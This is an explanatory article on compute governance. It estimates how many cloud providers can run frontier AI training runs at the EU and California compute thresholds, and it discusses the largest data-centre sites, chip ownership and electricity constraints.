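# The few cloud providers able to run frontier AI training, and what that means for compute governance

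## What is frontier training, and why would a regulator look at who supplies the computing?

Frontier training is the training of AI models at about the largest scale anyone attempts at the time. It takes enormous computing power, known as compute, from tens of thousands of specialised chips working together in very large data centres. Compute governance means overseeing AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting the compute that developers need. A government could act at several points, starting with the factories that make the chips. One approach is to work through the companies that supply compute on a large scale, on the theory that there are few of them and every frontier model needs one.

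### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model is a neural network, stored as a file of millions or billions of numbers called parameters or weights. To set those numbers during training, the developer's software shows the network some data, measures how far off its predictions are, adjusts the weights slightly and repeats, often over trillions of words and word fragments (tokens). Inference comes after training, when chips compute the finished model's answer to a user's question.

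A training run takes far more compute than producing any single answer, but models produce a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) estimated that this work, called inference, already accounted for most AI compute. A data centre's size alone therefore does not show whether anyone is training a frontier model inside it.

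Both jobs run on AI chips. Most of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first built to draw images and which do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, a common yardstick, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. Each of these operations is a FLOP, the unit used to measure the size of a training run. A single H100 working at half its peak speed would need about 6,400 years to finish a run of 10^26 FLOP (a 1 followed by 26 zeros).

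Developers therefore spread the work over thousands of chips, each handling a share of the data or a piece of the model. In ordinary training, the chips have to exchange results at every step before the next can begin, so slow links between them leave expensive hardware idle. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Governing Through the Cloud* that, with the technology of the time, a large training run needed its chips in one physical place. Sites have grown accordingly, and frontier AI facilities use as much power as small cities, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a tracker based on satellite images and permits. The largest in November 2026 was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and the record for computing capacity at a single site had been doubling every seven months since August 2024.

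### Owning, operating, renting and developing

Few AI developers build such places. Most rent chips over a network, which is what "the cloud" means here. The customer loads its own code and data onto machines in someone else's building and pays for the time. Someone who pays for a chatbot also uses distant chips, but only to run a model that another company has already trained. Heim and colleagues exclude that kind of service from their definition of compute provision because the customer has no control over what the hardware does.

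News stories tend to give one company's name to a data centre, which hides four separate jobs:

- The chip owner holds title to the hardware, perhaps only as an investor.
- The data-centre operator runs the building, with its power supply, cooling and guards.
- The compute provider makes the working chips available, either to customers or to its own AI teams.
- The AI developer designs the model and decides what the chips will train.

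Google can do all four jobs on its own sites, but in other cases they are split between companies. In March 2026, Meta agreed to take $12 billion of AI computing from Nebius, one of the newer cloud companies, called neoclouds, that mainly rent out AI chips. In that deal, Meta is the developer and Nebius is the compute provider. *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) points out that the power, the building, the chips and the service can each have a different owner. Meta also runs its own data centres, so it is a provider on one site and a customer on another.

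Other deals divide the remaining roles between companies. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported that OpenAI is leasing the campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, so the landlord and the developer are separate. The advisory newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *What Closed, and What Is Still Waiting*, describes a lease of up to $51.3 billion that gives SpaceX the use of GPUs it does not own.

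A rule written for "the owner of the data centre" may apply to a landlord who knows little about what the machines are doing, and a rule written for "the owner of the chips" may apply to a finance company. The compute provider is a more useful target because it assigns the machines and bills for their use. Heim and colleagues deliberately define "compute provider" to include firms that keep their computing for their own use, so that a developer can't escape a rule by calling its consumption internal.

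### How to measure a training run

The standard way to size a training run from the hardware is a multiplication:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose AI models give training compute as C = N × L × H × U. N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, and H is each chip's theoretical top speed in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that top speed the run achieves. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates each period separately and adds up the results.

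One of the Commission's examples is a small language model whose developer reported 370,000 hours of H100 time, or about 1.33 billion chip-seconds. At 989 trillion operations per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the total comes to roughly 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP is about 150 times larger. On the same assumptions, it would occupy some 23,000 H100s for 100 days, or 230,000 for ten days.

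A second method estimates compute from the size of the model and its training data. For the common type of language model that uses every parameter in every step, training compute is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens would take about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. The Commission accepts either method and asks for an estimate accurate to within 30%.

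The hardware-based method is more useful for oversight through suppliers. A company that rents out chips has N, L and H in its own records and has to estimate only the utilisation, whereas P and D describe the model, and developers often keep them secret. A provider could therefore estimate the size of a customer's run without reading the customer's code, at least if the whole run takes place on its machines.

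### The case for compute as a point of control

Most product regulation covers sale and use, and a government could try to regulate AI the same way. Sastry and colleagues give two reasons why that would not be enough for the most severe risks. First, a finished model is a file, so people can copy, publish or steal it and run it on a modest number of chips that inspectors are unlikely to find. Second, the harm can occur far from where the model runs. If someone uses a model to design a pathogen, for example, the design can travel anywhere. They conclude that some rules have to apply while developers are still making the model, and that compute is the most practical input to watch. They credit Tim Hwang, who wrote about the importance of compute in 2018, but they make the case at length and base it on four properties of compute.

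Compute is detectable because a large run needs thousands of chips in a building with heavy power and cooling equipment, and such buildings show up in satellite images and permit files. It is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them, as a last resort by shutting them off. Nobody can keep others from using a published algorithm. For example, the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

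Compute is also quantifiable. An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but there is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent. Finally, the supply chain for compute is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on lithography machines that only ASML makes, while Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) describe the market for renting out computing as significantly concentrated, but they find the extreme concentration further up the chain, in chip design, chipmaking equipment and fabrication.

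These properties give a government less than they may seem to. Satellite images can reveal a building, but they can't show which models are in it, and most data centres also run plenty of work unrelated to AI. Sastry and colleagues concede that finding this out would require the owners to monitor how customers use the machines and report it, which would obviously intrude on customers' privacy. Excludability is limited too, because the company holding the chips is the one that can cut a customer off, and a government can use that power only as far as it can give the company orders. Governments therefore depend on compute providers both to learn how the machines are used and to cut customers off, which is much of the reason to care how many providers there are.

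### Compute thresholds

A regulator who wants to cover only frontier models can separate them from other models with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. A threshold is convenient because a developer can estimate the compute for a run before starting it, whereas nobody can test what a model can do until some version of it exists.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which classes it as a model with systemic risk, according to the text in force in July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can also decide to put a model in that class regardless of its training compute, and it can amend the threshold.

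California's SB 53 draws the line ten times higher. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it adds in any fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies later. Both laws place their main duties on the AI developer. (The EU text calls the developer a "provider", meaning a provider of models, which invites confusion with companies that provide compute.)

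Whether a model crosses the threshold also depends on which compute counts. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer generates 100 private samples of artificial training data and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Failed experiments do not count. In distillation, where a larger model's outputs are used to train a smaller one, the compute used to train the larger model does not count toward the smaller model's total. A small model can therefore benefit a good deal from a very large training run and still stay under the threshold.

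Compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 operations to train, a hundredth of the EU threshold of 10^25. Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield counted three or four models above the EU threshold in March 2024. Two years later, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. California's law provides for a yearly review of its definitions, beginning by January 2027. Among other things, the reviewers must consider whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model falls under the law, and a compute provider is an obvious candidate.

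### The claim about the number of providers

It is commonly claimed that fewer than ten providers can run frontier training, and that this small number makes oversight practical. Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers play a role similar to that of banks. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, governments require banks to verify their customers' identities and keep records of them, and they rely on banks to notice suspicious transactions that governments could not find alone. Each compute provider typically serves several AI developers and can identify the few customers whose usage is large enough to matter. Heim and colleagues also write that providers with frontier capacity are "much fewer in number than banks".

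The same paper names nine companies as the most notable hyperscalers, the very large data-centre owners: Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, Oracle, Apple, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. A company on that list can't necessarily train a frontier model, and the list omits SpaceX, which now has the largest AI data centre in the world. The size of the training run matters at least as much as which companies are counted. By the formula above, a run using about 2,300 H100s for 100 days can pass the EU's threshold, while passing California's in the same time takes ten times as many chips.

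## How many providers can run a frontier training run?

The number of providers able to run a frontier training run depends mostly on the size of the run. At 40% utilisation, an H100 with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second does roughly 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days (10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds). A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore needs about 2,900 H100s for 100 days, a run of 10^26 about 29,000, and a run of 10^27 about 290,000.

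Other assumptions would change these chip counts. Each would fall by a fifth at the 50% utilisation in the European Commission's example, and by half if the developer were willing to wait 200 days. An H100's peak speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here, so a developer that trains mostly in 8-bit might need little more than half the chips. Together, the three changes would reduce the counts by a factor of about five, which is still less than the step from one size of run to the next.

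### How large are frontier runs now?

Developers now disclose little about the compute used to train their models, so most figures are outside estimates, and the best-known ones are getting old. *Power & grid demand*, a web page that republishes Epoch AI's data, gives about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's xAI, and about 3 × 10^26 for its predecessor, Grok 3. It gives about 4 × 10^26 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but only 6 × 10^25 for the later GPT-5, so a newer and better model doesn't always mean a larger run. By the arithmetic above, Grok 4 would have needed about 145,000 H100s for 100 days, and GPT-5 about 18,000. The GPT-5 estimate is below California's threshold.

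Training compute for frontier language models had been growing four to five times a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), but there is little data on closed models after early 2025. If growth had continued at that pace from Grok 3 (February 2025), the largest runs at the end of 2026 would be around 4 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take more than a million H100s for 100 days. GPT-5 is a good reason not to rely on that extrapolation. For late 2026, 10^27 FLOP seems a fair working figure for a frontier run, since it is only twice the estimate for Grok 4. By the same reasoning, 10^26 is low, and 10^25 is a size that developers passed years ago.

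### Who owns the chips

The five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Nobody publishes a register of chips, so the estimate starts from sales. Nvidia tells investors roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers, which has been around half. Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides that share among the individual companies using financial analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's equipment spending. For instance, it raises Meta's share of Nvidia's 2025 sales from about 11% to 13% because Meta's spending had grown too fast for the lower figure to be plausible.

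Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips, TPUs and Trainium, and Epoch AI assigns all of these to the company that designed them. This helps explain why the five hold only about 60% of Nvidia computing capacity but 71% of the total.

The estimate measures capacity by peak speed, which can differ from how useful a chip is in practice, and it doesn't capture every owner. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. It assumes that these chips passed through smaller buyers, which would leave the hyperscalers' share unchanged. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company rather than to the developer using them, which suits a count of providers.

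The big five hold 71% of the roughly 20 million H100e that companies had bought by the end of 2025, which leaves nearly 6 million with others. In principle, that is enough for twenty runs of 10^27 FLOP at once, or two hundred runs of 10^26. Whether anyone outside the big five could carry out even one of these runs depends on how many of those chips are in the same place.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI's *Data centers*, which covered 99 sites in late November 2026, ranked Colossus 2 first by both computing capacity and power. Colossus 2 belongs to SpaceXAI, the AI business SpaceX gained by acquiring xAI. The table lists each main candidate's largest site with an identified owner. The figures are Epoch AI's latest available estimates, and the figure for CoreWeave is a projection from June.

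| Company | Largest site | Capacity (H100e) | IT power | Rents to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI | Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW | Yes, since 2026 |
| Oracle | Stargate Abilene, Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | Yes; OpenAI uses this site |
| Amazon | New Carlisle, Indiana | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | Yes; Anthropic uses this site |
| Meta | Prometheus, Ohio | 770,000 | 676 MW | No cloud division |
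| Microsoft | Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 769,000 | 636 MW | Yes; OpenAI probably shares this site |
| Google | Pryor (North), Oklahoma | 637,000 | Below 473 MW | Yes, through Google Cloud |
| CoreWeave | Denton, Texas | About 250,000 (852,000 across all sites at the end of 2025) | 850 MW across all sites | Yes, its main business |
| ByteDance (possibly) | VNET Bayin Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia | 108,000 | 221 MW | Yes, through its cloud arm |
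| Huawei | Horinger, Inner Mongolia | 81,000 | 170 MW | Yes, through Huawei Cloud |
| Alibaba | Zhangbei, Hebei | 32,000 | 169 MW | Yes, through Alibaba Cloud |

For most of November, New Carlisle ranked first by power and Colossus 2 ranked first by computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Data centers*, in the version from just before a revision on 27 November, listed New Carlisle at 1,037 MW and 818,000 H100e, and Colossus 2 at 946 MW and 1,112,000 H100e.

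The difference comes from the chips. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). The roughly 500,000 running there in October 2025 amounted to 300,000 H100e, or 0.6 each. Colossus 2 uses Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the first 110,000 amounted to 278,000 H100e, or about 2.5 each. A Blackwell chip draws more electricity than a Trainium2 but provides more computing power per watt. New Carlisle gets about 790 H100e per megawatt, and Colossus 2 gets nearly 1,200. Ranking companies by megawatts therefore overstates the training capacity of those with less efficient chips, so the H100e column is the better guide.

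The November revision also shows how rough these numbers are. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) raised the estimate for Colossus 2 by a third in one day, mostly by adding about 145,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and listed the change as a correction rather than construction progress. Epoch AI expects true capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate 80% of the time for sites that have held the record, and within a factor of 1.5 for other sites. Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta are only 1,000 H100e apart, so the estimates can't establish which is larger. The roughly sixfold gap between Google's Pryor site and the largest Chinese site is far too large for such errors to explain.

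The Chinese entries are the least certain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) says only that the chips possibly belong to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) gives 32,000 H100e for a site that Epoch AI had estimated at 130,000 in June. Huawei's figure seems firmer, since Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) tracks the campus building by building, including the motion of cooling fans in satellite images. All three sites provide much less computing per megawatt than the American sites in the table.

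The database may also be missing some large sites. Epoch AI reported that it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute by September 2026, and its researchers have looked hardest for the biggest sites and for American ones. They have also been unable to identify whose chips are in at least one very large site, DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia. That site had 473 MW of IT power in November, and Epoch AI had projected in June that it would reach about 490,000 H100e by October.

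### Which definitions give fewer than ten

Six companies have a tracked site that could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days: SpaceXAI, Oracle, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Google. The chips at Nusajaya may belong to a seventh. All of the six but Meta rent computing to outsiders, which leaves five cloud providers. On this definition, the common claim that only a few cloud providers can run frontier training is correct.

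The count gets closer to ten if the run can take slightly longer. Three other sites fall just short of 290,000 H100e. CoreWeave's Denton site should have about 250,000. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, opened a site with 253,000 on 1 December, mainly for OpenAI. Fluidstack, another neocloud, was due to reach about 270,000 at its Lake Mariner site by the end of October. Each could finish the same run in 107 to 116 days. Allowing 16 more days therefore raises the count from six to nine, or to ten with Nusajaya. "Fewer than ten" is about right for a run of this size, but it is a poor basis for a precise rule.

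The number of sites that are large enough falls quickly as runs grow. A run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days needs about 870,000 H100e on one site, which only Colossus 2 and Abilene have. Only Colossus 2 can complete 5 × 10^27 FLOP in that time, and it is barely big enough. If frontier runs have grown as fast as the old trend suggests, developers must be running them for longer, using 8-bit arithmetic or combining several sites.

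The claim fails at 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold. CoreWeave, Fluidstack, G42 and Huawei all have sites well above 29,000 H100e, which brings the total from six to at least ten. Alibaba's site and the neocloud Nscale's site in Portugal have about 32,000 each, which exceeds 29,000 by less than the margin of error. ByteDance belongs on the list if the chips in Inner Mongolia are its own. Tesla may also belong on it, since it told investors that it had 120,000 H100e of training capacity in September 2025, though that figure may cover more than one site.

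Nobody seems to have a full list of the providers that can run 10^25 FLOP of training, the EU's threshold, but there are certainly dozens. The clusters in *Power & grid demand* include 10,000 H100s belonging to the start-up Imbue, 8,192 at the European cloud company Sesterce and 8,000 at a Nebius site in Finland. Each is about three times the size needed for a run at the threshold. In *Built for Purpose?*, a policy brief for the think tank interface and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, Sieker (2025) counted 36 models above the threshold by October 2025, 25 of them made by five developers. The EU is setting up 19 publicly supported "AI factories" with up to 25,000 H100e each. One of the largest could complete a 10^25 FLOP run in about twelve days.

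All these counts assume that a run stays on one site and has the site to itself, and both assumptions are doubtful. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, published by Microsoft, describes the company's Fairwater data centres as a network of sites working on a single training job. Epoch AI wrote in June 2026 that joining campuses this way was still uncommon and that companies had demonstrated it only below frontier scale. If it becomes routine, a company's total stock of chips will matter more than the size of its largest site. That would help CoreWeave, which had 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, a stock that would have been enough for a run of 10^27. Google, which has no site in the top five, would benefit even more because it owned about 5 million H100e at that time, more than any other company and enough on paper for a run of 10^28.

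It would do less for the smaller neoclouds. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it was larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If so, CoreWeave's total implies that those 15 would average less than 57,000 H100e each.

The second assumption makes the counts too high. Anthropic, Cursor (a maker of coding software) and SpaceXAI itself all use Colossus 2, and most large sites are used to answer users' questions as well as to train models. Long contracts, such as OpenAI's at Abilene and Anthropic's at New Carlisle, reserve much of the remaining capacity. A new developer looking for 290,000 chips in one place would find far fewer than six companies with that many to spare, though the exact number isn't public.

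Counting data centre landlords, rather than the companies that own or assign the chips, gives yet another list. It would include QTS and DayOne, neither of which necessarily decides what the machines do. At Fairwater Atlanta, for example, QTS built the data centre and Microsoft is its tenant, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* (2026).

### The list from 2024

Some of the confidence that only a few providers can run frontier training probably comes from the list of hyperscalers that Heim and colleagues published in 2024. Their summary names eight companies, and a footnote adds Alibaba to make nine. Neither figure is a count of the companies that could complete a frontier run.

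Of the companies on the 2024 list, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle still pass the 10^27 test. Alibaba and ByteDance are well below it, and Apple and Tencent don't appear as chip owners in the site data that Epoch AI published in June 2026. The list left out SpaceX and CoreWeave, which is probably the sixth-largest owner of Nvidia computing capacity. The total is about the same as in 2024, but nearly half the names have changed. A law that named the 2024 companies would now cover Apple's data centres but not Colossus 2.

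### Is the number rising?

SpaceXAI's move into renting out compute shows how quickly a company can become a provider. xAI built its two Colossus sites for its own models. Epoch AI reported that in May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has close to 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, from the newsletter measuredai, describes two further deals. Cursor signed in April, offering data and intellectual property instead of cash, and trained part of its Composer model on Colossus 2. In June SpaceX announced that it would buy Cursor outright. The same month, SpaceX gave Reflection AI, a start-up building open models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, immediate access to Nvidia chips at Colossus 2. At least one of SpaceX's rental agreements lets either side end it with 90 days' notice.

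These deals added one company to those that rent out enough chips for a frontier run, within a few months and without a new building. The number of companies that own enough chips stayed the same. Meta could also start renting out its capacity, and SpaceXAI could stop, so a regulator that counted only companies with outside customers would have to keep revising its list.

The neoclouds are a slower and probably more lasting source of new providers. Sieker notes that many of them began as cryptocurrency miners and already had buildings with plenty of power and cooling. CoreWeave went from 53,000 chips at the end of 2023 to about 520,000 two years later. Chip buying may be shifting away from the hyperscalers more widely. In the quarter to January 2026, Nvidia's accounts show sales growing fastest among its other customers, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate of the big five's share of Nvidia's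 AI chip sales for that quarter to 53%. One quarter isn't enough to establish a trend, and the five still bought more than all other customers combined.

If every project that Epoch AI tracks finished on schedule, five more companies would each have over 290,000 H100e on a single site by the start of 2028. Fluidstack would be first, with 470,000 in March 2027. The possible ByteDance site in Inner Mongolia would follow with 341,000 in the third quarter, then Nscale in Portugal with 470,000. G42 would have about 2 million by January 2028 and CoreWeave 480,000 at a site called Helios. Eleven companies would then be able to do a run of 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or ten if the Inner Mongolian chips belong to a company already counted. Data centres open late more often than early, so 2028 may be optimistic. But for a run of this size, the claim that "fewer than ten" companies can do it will perhaps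 stay true for only another year or two.

AI developers may also become providers, with themselves as their main customers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing they use, but both are reportedly interested in owning some, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's TPUs in 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Governments are also trying to create new providers. In April 2025 the European Commission proposed five "gigafactories" for training and running frontier models, each with at least 100,000 H100e. A €20 billion fund would pay about a third of the capital costs. By November 2026 the plan had grown to seven sites for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. A gigafactory of the minimum size could complete a training run of about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, somewhat more than the estimate for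 Grok 3.

Sieker doubts that anyone in Europe would use a gigafactory for a frontier training run. Data centres of this kind usually depend on an anchor customer, a single large AI developer that keeps the machines busy. Europe had only one leading developer, Mistral, which had made two of the 36 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Sieker expects the gigafactories to do better by serving many companies, start-ups and universities with modest computing needs. That may be a good use of public money, but it would not change the number of providers doing frontier runs.

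The record the gigafactories would be measured against is also rising quickly. When the Commission announced them, the largest AI data centre in the world had about 200,000 H100e, so one gigafactory would have been half the record size. Against Colossus 2 in November 2026, it would be about 7%. The single-site record doubles every seven months, which means it grows 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI fitted that trend to only ten record-holding observations, and when it randomly varied the data to reflect the errors in it, most of the results fell between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. Even at 2.3 times a year, a site that matches today's record but takes two years to build would be about a fifth of the record size when it opens.

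So it makes sense to compare providers with the largest site of the time as well as with a fixed size of run. In June 2025, when New Carlisle led with 300,000 H100e, only Amazon, SpaceXAI and, just barely, Microsoft had a site at least half that large. In November 2026 five companies had a site at least half the size of Colossus 2, and Google's largest was not far short of that. The top group has grown even by this stricter measure, but the companies added are hyperscalers. CoreWeave's Denton site is about a sixth the size of Colossus 2. G42's 2 million H100e would be well under half of the roughly 5.2 million that Epoch AI now projects Hyperion, a Meta site due in 2028, will eventually hold.

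The newcomers may be able to close some of the gap before much larger sites arrive. In June Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. After that, Hyperion and another very large site, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, should bring the size of the largest site back to its earlier trend.

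## How far does electricity limit the number?

A training run needs its chips, and therefore its electricity, in one place. A company with ten 40 MW sites has as much power as one with a single 400 MW site, but it can't use all of that power for one run unless it can link the sites.

A developer can make up for a small site by training for longer. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, pointed out in 2024 that GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute to train as GPT-3, on a cluster only six times as fast, because the run lasted 95 days instead of 15 and made better use of the chips. Further gains from longer runs are limited, because chips and algorithms improve so quickly that a developer planning a run of more than about 14 months would do better to start later on better hardware. A run of 10^27 FLOP takes 290,000 H100s for 100 days. Extending it to 14 months would still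 take about 68,000 H100s and would delay the model by almost 11 months.

### From chips to megawatts

An H100 draws 700 watts, and a server usually holds eight of them, according to *Read at your own risk*, the notes to a model of data centre capacity. Epoch AI's *Estimation* multiplies the chip's rating by 1.82 to include the server's ordinary processors, storage and other parts, which brings an eight-chip server to about 10.2 kW. Switches between the servers and other computing equipment add another 14%, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of data centre power. This total is called the IT power.

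Cooling, lighting and electrical losses come on top. At peak, Epoch AI assumes that they add 20% at the hyperscalers' sites and 40% elsewhere.

| What the figure includes | Multiplier | Watts per chip | 300,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip alone | – | 700 | 210 MW |
| Whole server | 1.82 | 1,274 | 382 MW |
| All computing equipment (IT power) | 1.14 | 1,452 | 436 MW |
| Whole site, hyperscaler | 1.2 | 1,743 | 523 MW |
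| Whole site, other operators | 1.4 | 2,033 | 610 MW |

Colossus 1 can be used to check these multipliers. It had about 100,000 H100e in September 2024, when Epoch AI put its IT power at 139 MW. The same ratio gives 417 MW for 300,000 H100e, which is within 5% of the figure in the table.

Newer chips need much less electricity for the same computing capacity. 300,000 H100e would take about 250 MW of IT power, or 350 MW for the whole site, at the power-to-capacity ratio of Colossus 2, which uses Blackwell chips. New Carlisle had 398 MW of IT power when it reached 300,000 H100e in June 2025. The same capacity would take 630 MW at the ratio of Huawei's Horinger site. A company that can't buy the best chips may therefore need two and a half times as much electricity for the same training run.

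The size of the run matters even more. With Blackwell chips, a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days needs only about 25 MW of IT power, and a run of 10^25 needs 2.5 MW. Electricity therefore barely limits who can train a model at California's threshold, and has almost no effect at the EU's. It becomes a serious obstacle at 10^27, where a provider needs roughly 250 to 400 MW on one site, and larger runs need even more.

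### Connecting to the grid

A company that wants hundreds of megawatts has to apply to the local utility. The utility and the regional grid operator study whether the existing lines and power stations can carry the extra load. If they can't, someone has to build more before the site can draw its full power. American utilities didn't expect this demand. Their forecasts of growth in peak demand by 2030 are six times what they were three years earlier, according to *The data center era that's reshaping America* (VandeHei, 2026).

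The wait for a grid connection depends heavily on location. IFP called the grid a poor option because of ten-year delays, but that figure covers permits for new transmission lines and the connection of new power stations. A data centre near a line with spare capacity may connect much sooner. A company that found a good location in 2023 has an advantage that later entrants can't easily copy.

The US government is trying to shorten the process. In October 2025 the energy secretary directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the interstate grid, to consider reforms for "large loads". FERC generally defines these as customers needing more than 20 MW, so even a site for a 10^26 FLOP run would qualify. On 18 June 2026 the commission began proceedings against the rules of each regional grid operator under its authority, as National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action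 on Co-Located Load* (2026) reported.

American Action Forum's *FERC Data Center Orders Accelerate Grid Connection* estimates that a general rule would probably have taken two to five years. FERC instead issued six orders with deadlines of 30 and 60 days. The orders don't impose a single national tariff, according to Willkie's *FERC Directs Grid Operators to Reform Procedures for Large Loads* (2026), so each region will keep its own terms. Faster procedures also don't make power lines quicker to build.

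Very rich customers get caught up in this process too. *Microsoft, PowerHouse Hillwood dispute data center service agreements* (Howland, 2026) reported that Microsoft was contesting the terms for data centres in Wisconsin, saying the terms failed to protect ratepayers. In Illinois, the developer PowerHouse Hillwood accused the utility ComEd of using its monopoly to stop a project.

Equipment can also cause delays. Nearly every large site needs a substation with transformers to lower the grid's voltage to a level the buildings can use, and a site that generates its own power also needs turbines or other generators. VandeHei describes the hyperscalers as competing with everyone else for turbines, cooling systems and land. If factories can't expand quickly, a company that outbids a poorer buyer gets its equipment sooner by making that buyer wait longer.

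Data centres also typically need building, water and air permits from local authorities. Air permits are required because even backup diesel generators pollute when they run. Politics has made approval harder to get. In August 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott froze new data centres. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, imposed strict requirements on new ones, a year after he boasted about attracting a huge one. In Michigan, the Republican candidate for the Senate backed a one-year moratorium.

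Companies have offered money to calm the opposition. Anthropic, for example, has promised to pay for the grid upgrades its sites require and to cover related increases in electricity prices. In *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers*, Lorica (2026) welcomes this but objects that data centres can also harm neighbours in ways that don't appear on an electricity bill, such as through noise and pollution.

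### Generating power on site

The main way round the queue is to generate electricity at the data centre itself, which the industry calls "behind-the-meter" power. IFP considered this the most viable way to build a 5 GW cluster in the United States within five years. It expected gas turbines to supply most of the power at first, and existing nuclear plants some of it, with small reactors and geothermal plants added later.

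Colossus 2 is the best-known example of fast construction. xAI bought a warehouse in Memphis in March 2025 and had 200 MW running there six months later, according to Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* reports that xAI sidestepped permitting rules by acquiring energy infrastructure in nearby Mississippi, and that more than a gigawatt would come online by the end of that quarter. This forecast was far too optimistic. Epoch AI still put the site at 239 MW of IT power in January 2026 and at 946 MW in June.

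On-site generators cost billions of dollars, but that is little compared with the cost of the data center they supply. Lorica cites a report that Anthropic is spending $3.4 billion on gas-fired generators with a capacity of 1.7 GW, or $2 billion per gigawatt. A site with one gigawatt of IT power needs up to 1.4 GW in total, so its generators would cost up to $2.8 billion at that price. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of such a site at about $38 billion, so the generators come to roughly 7% of it. Fuel and any spare generators to cover breakdowns would be extra, and one reported deal is thin evidence for a market price. Still, the chips would cost far more than the generators even if generator prices doubled.

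The turbines' effects on other people are harder to put a price on. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, is suing xAI for allegedly running turbines without permits, and residents of Southaven, Mississippi, are suing it over noise and vibration. If the plaintiffs win, other companies may find it harder to install turbines before getting permits.

A data centre can also sit beside an existing power station and take electricity from it directly. The company then doesn't have to build its own plant, but this can leave less power for everyone else on the grid. FERC has been working out the terms for these arrangements in one large region, PJM, and issued another order in that case on the same day in June. On-site generation usually doesn't remove the need for a grid connection either. Epoch AI expects almost every site that starts on its own power to join the grid eventually, so for many companies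 the turbines are a way to start operating before they are connected.

### How fast are the largest sites growing?

The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. It rose from 237 MW in August 2024, at a Google campus in Nebraska, to 946 MW in June 2026. Epoch AI fitted the trend to just six records, and its 90% confidence interval for the doubling time is eight to 13 months.

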